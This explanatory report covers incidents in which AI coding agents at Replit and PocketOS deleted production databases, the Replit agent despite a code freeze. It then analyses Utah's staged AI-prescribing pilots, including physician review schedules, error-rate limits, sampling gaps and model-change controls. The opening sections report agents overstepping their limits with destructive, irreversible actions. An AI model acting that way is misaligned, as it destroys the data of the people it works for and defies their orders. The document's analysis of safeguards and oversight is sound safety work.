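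Backups are the last protection, and they help only if the credentials that can delete the data can't also delete the copies. In the PocketOS case, one call removed the database and made its attached backups unavailable to the customer. Railway now delays the deletion of backups too, and its guide recommends that customers also keep database dumps they control. A bank could store these dumps with another provider, under a login that no agent can reach, and regularly restore one to check that it works. The copies also have to be recent. A daily copy limits the loss to about a day's records, but PocketOS's newest usable backup was three months old.

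### Who was responsible

Lemkin asked how anyone could use a tool in production if it "ignores all orders and deletes your database". Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, largely accepted the blame. He called the deletion unacceptable and offered a refund, according to SFist (2025). Besides separating the databases, Replit promised one-click restoration, better documentation access for the agent, and a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making them. SaaStr welcomed these measures but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a code freeze.

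The parties to the PocketOS incident agreed less. Crane blamed Cursor for advertising protections that didn't stop the command, and Railway for its tokens, instant deletion and backups. Cooper told Leib that a "rogue customer AI" with a fully privileged token had called an outdated part of the API. Abdelwahab conceded that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious. Tom's Hardware found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, so there is no public explanation of why Cursor's protections didn't stop the command.

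Railway was best placed to prevent a permanent loss, although PocketOS could have kept the token off the machine and Cursor could have blocked the command. Railway had already built the 48-hour delay for its dashboard, and at least one employee knew by 13 April that the API lacked it. Railway added the delay to the API within four days of the PocketOS deletion.

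## Utah's staged release of AI prescribing

Utah is testing whether AI systems can prescribe safely as physicians check less of their work. Like Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions, a physician's check of a prescription leaves time to catch a mistake before it does lasting harm. The stages of Utah's pilots differ in how many of the AI's decisions a physician reviews and whether the review comes before or after the prescription goes out. Every patient in the pilots deals with the AI, unlike in a canary release, where only some users get the new version.

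Each pilot operates under an agreement that suspends some state rules for one company for a limited time. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy negotiates these agreements, but the head of the agency that regulates the industry must also sign them, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

### New prescriptions for acne

On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne to adults in Utah. The service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The AI works from images of the patient's face and structured clinical data. It can choose only from preapproved topical treatments, and the pilot excludes oral medicines and severe acne (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*).

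The short list works like a permission on a database, because it limits the damage a bad output can do. It doesn't stop the AI from choosing the wrong cream or mistaking another skin condition for acne. Physicians have to catch those errors, and they check less as the pilot goes on. They approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. Up to the 500th patient, they review each day's prescriptions afterwards, and from then on they check a weekly sample. (ASCO AI in Oncology describes the middle stage as covering 500 patients, which could also mean 500 more.)

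### The earlier pilot for renewals

Utah had already let the company Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft". A renewal works as follows:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs an old prescription label or pill bottle.
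2. The AI reads the drug and dose from the photo and checks them against Surescripts, an outside source of prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a physician takes over.
3. The AI asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness.
4. It applies clinical guidelines, then either sends the renewal to the pharmacy or refers the case to a physician.

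Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that an AI issued the renewal and can refer it to a physician.

| | Nolla | Doctronic |
|---|---|---|
| Task | New prescriptions for acne | Renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days |
| Physician approves each decision in advance | First 100 patients | First 250 patients |
| Physician reviews each decision afterwards | Up to the 500th patient | Next 1,000 patients |
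| Physician reviews a sample | Weekly | 5–10% of renewals, monthly |

Nolla's AI gets less review than Doctronic's, although it has the harder task of starting a treatment instead of continuing one that a clinician chose. The difference in drugs may justify this, since a mistake with the blood thinners or antidepressants on Doctronic's list can do far more harm than a mistake with an acne cream.

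### What a clean record can show

Suppose physicians find no errors in $n$ patients. The true error rate $p$ could still be above zero, and its 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Patients reviewed without an error | Upper limit if physicians recognise every error | Upper limit if they recognise 70% |
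|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.2% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| 500 | 0.60% | 0.85% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.34% |

A clean record for Nolla's first 100 patients would therefore be compatible with about 3,000 wrong prescriptions per 100,000 patients. The limits also assume that the cases are independent and that neither the system nor its patients change. People who sign up early may be younger or healthier than those who sign up later. A physician who reviews a prescription on the day it goes out also can't see harms that appear later, such as a cream irritating the skin after three weeks.

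The upper limits are much higher for small groups. If ten of Nolla's first 100 patients have dark skin, a clean record among those ten leaves an upper limit of 26%. A system that works from photographs could plausibly do worse for one skin tone than another. Doctronic has a similar problem with individual drugs. Its list covers 191 drugs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, so 250 patients who renew one drug each provide an average of 1.3 cases per drug.

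*The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, describes a stricter rule in which physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The list has at least nine classes, so this would take at least 2,250 reviews. In the signed agreement, the figure is 250 patients in total.

### Agreement with physicians

Clinicians will probably disagree with the AI at least once in the first 100 patients. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in real cases. If they disagree with 4%, the expected number of disagreements in 100 patients is four, and the chance of none is under 2%. With four disagreements in 100, the upper limit on the true disagreement rate is about 9%. The state then has to judge how serious each disagreement is.

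When an AI and a clinician disagree, the AI isn't always wrong. In its application to the state, Doctronic cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases and its main diagnosis matched in 81%. Experts reviewed the cases where the diagnoses differed and judged that the AI had performed better in 36.1% of them. The study provides little evidence about how safe the renewals are, because Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle co-wrote it and urgent care is a different task from renewals.

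Agreement can also hide errors. A physician who sees the AI's recommendation first may accept a choice they would not have made alone, particularly after approving dozens of good ones. The pilots could measure this by having physicians decide a random share of cases before they see the AI's answer. If a second physician also decided those cases, the state would learn how often two physicians disagree, which it needs to know to judge whether 96% agreement is good.

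The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that, in comparisons with clinicians' decisions, the incidents so far in Doctronic's pilot were rated from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". This is mildly reassuring about severity, but calculating an error rate would require the number of incidents and renewals.

### What sampling can miss

Once physicians review only a sample, most errors reach patients without any physician seeing them. Suppose Doctronic's AI handles 1,000 renewals a month and gets 1% wrong. Physicians who check 5% of them have a 39% chance of seeing at least one of the ten errors, and those who check 10% have a 63% chance. Finding a single error is weak evidence of a high error rate, because a system that gets only 0.2% wrong would produce at least one error in 18% of samples of 100.

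Doctronic also has a language model review every conversation, including those that physicians skip, but the model may miss the same errors as the AI it is checking. Physicians could read every conversation that the model flags, every renewal of a high-risk drug such as a blood thinner, and a random sample of the rest. The random sample is needed to estimate how many errors the model misses.

### When the system changes

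The Doctronic agreement doesn't require the count to restart when the company changes its model or prompt. It doesn't specify a model version or require the company to announce a new one, although the Office can request any relevant information in the monthly reports. The drug list is more tightly controlled, because the AI may not renew a drug outside the list attached to the agreement, and amendments must be in writing. But the agreement doesn't require a new period of full review when a drug is added.

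This gap matters because Doctronic plans to feed clinical outcomes back into training and regularly update guidelines and safety settings. If the company replaces the model after 1,250 clean reviews, the 0.24% limit applies only to the old model, and physicians won't have fully reviewed any cases from the new one. If it replaces the model after the 1,000th patient, the last 250 reviews support only a limit of 1.2%.

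Nolla's terms are stricter about amendments. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires every party to sign any change to the company's proposal, which contains its safety protocol. This may cover a new model or a reworded prompt, depending on how closely the proposal describes the model and prompts.

Doctronic could restart the process without repeating all 1,250 reviews for every small edit. It will have a growing set of cases with physicians' verdicts, and it could run each new version on the recorded information before release. This would reveal many changes in the final decision, but not whether the new version asks patients worse questions. To check the questions, physicians could again approve the next 100 renewals in advance after a new model, and perhaps the next 20 after a new prompt. Twenty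 cases without an error would rule out only error rates above about 14%, but reviewing them could reveal an obvious fault.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure for this problem in AI medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which lists specific future changes, how each will be tested, the results it must achieve, and its risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application as long as they pass the tests. Changes outside the plan may need a new review. Utah could likewise let Doctronic deploy a retrained model if it matches physicians' verdicts on a fixed set of cases, but require new approval for a model from another supplier. Such plans work best when the company controls its own model, because a company that rents one can't list changes that its provider hasn't announced.

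The FDA may not get involved in Utah's pilots. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the state can waive only its own rules, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA review. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the agency had signalled it did not plan to intervene in the renewal program. For now, the state's agreements are therefore the main control on changes.

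### Who can stop a pilot

Either the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy or Doctronic can end their agreement at any time and for any reason. The Office's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox* states that the Office can end any such agreement and can immediately remove a company that breaks the terms. Doctronic's agreement doesn't specify which finding would lead the Office to stop the pilot.

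The agreement sets no pass mark for any of its benchmarks, which include how often the AI agrees with physicians, the share of renewals that patients or pharmacists refer to a physician, patient satisfaction and speed. Doctronic must report every harmful outcome it learns of, but the agreement sets no deadline for doing so. Patient satisfaction is a weak measure of safety for the same reason that users' ratings were a weak test of GPT-4o.

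A fixed rule would make the decision more predictable, though any rule would sometimes pass an unsafe system or hold back a safe one. If the state required 250 patients without a serious error before the AI could issue renewals on its own, a system with a true serious-error rate of 1% would pass 8% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% would pass 78% of the time. With Nolla's 100 patients instead of 250, the worse system would pass 37% of the time. The state could also require the company to return to advance approval after any serious error, to protect patients while physicians look for the cause.

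### Access, cost and the physicians' objections

The argument for the pilots is that many people struggle to see a doctor. According to Doctronic's application, all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least part of the county. Dinsmore puts the price of an AI renewal at $4, while a video visit with one of Doctronic's physicians costs $39. Some patients would otherwise go without treatment, so the AI's errors have to be weighed against both physicians' errors and the harm of a missed prescription.

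Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that patients' failure to take their medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States. Renewals can prevent only some of these deaths, since people also forget their pills or stop taking them because of side effects. The pilot's benchmarks include how long a renewal takes but not whether patients miss fewer doses, so meeting them would not show that the pilot achieves the main benefit Doctronic expects.

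In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board called for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) also complained that it had learned of the agreement late. The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce answered that a physician was still approving every renewal, and that the company would have to demonstrate "consistent safety" before this changed. It also invited the board to review the data, though the board has only an advisory role. This answer was a good reason not to suspend the pilot that day, but it didn't address the board's fear of renewals without enough clinical oversight.

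The consumer group Public Citizen made the same objection in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), warning that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Permanent review of every case would meet this objection, but it would use up much of the physician time that the AI is supposed to save.

Utah's own draft law of 24 November 2026 partly supports the critics. Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that review would count as meaningful only if a clinician evaluates "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. Checking only a sample, or checking afterwards, would not count. Systems reviewed in these ways could operate only under a temporary agreement like those for the current pilots, and no agreement could waive malpractice liability. Hospitals would also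 have to record which version of each AI tool they run. Utah would need the same record from Nolla and Doctronic to restart the count of reviewed patients after a change.
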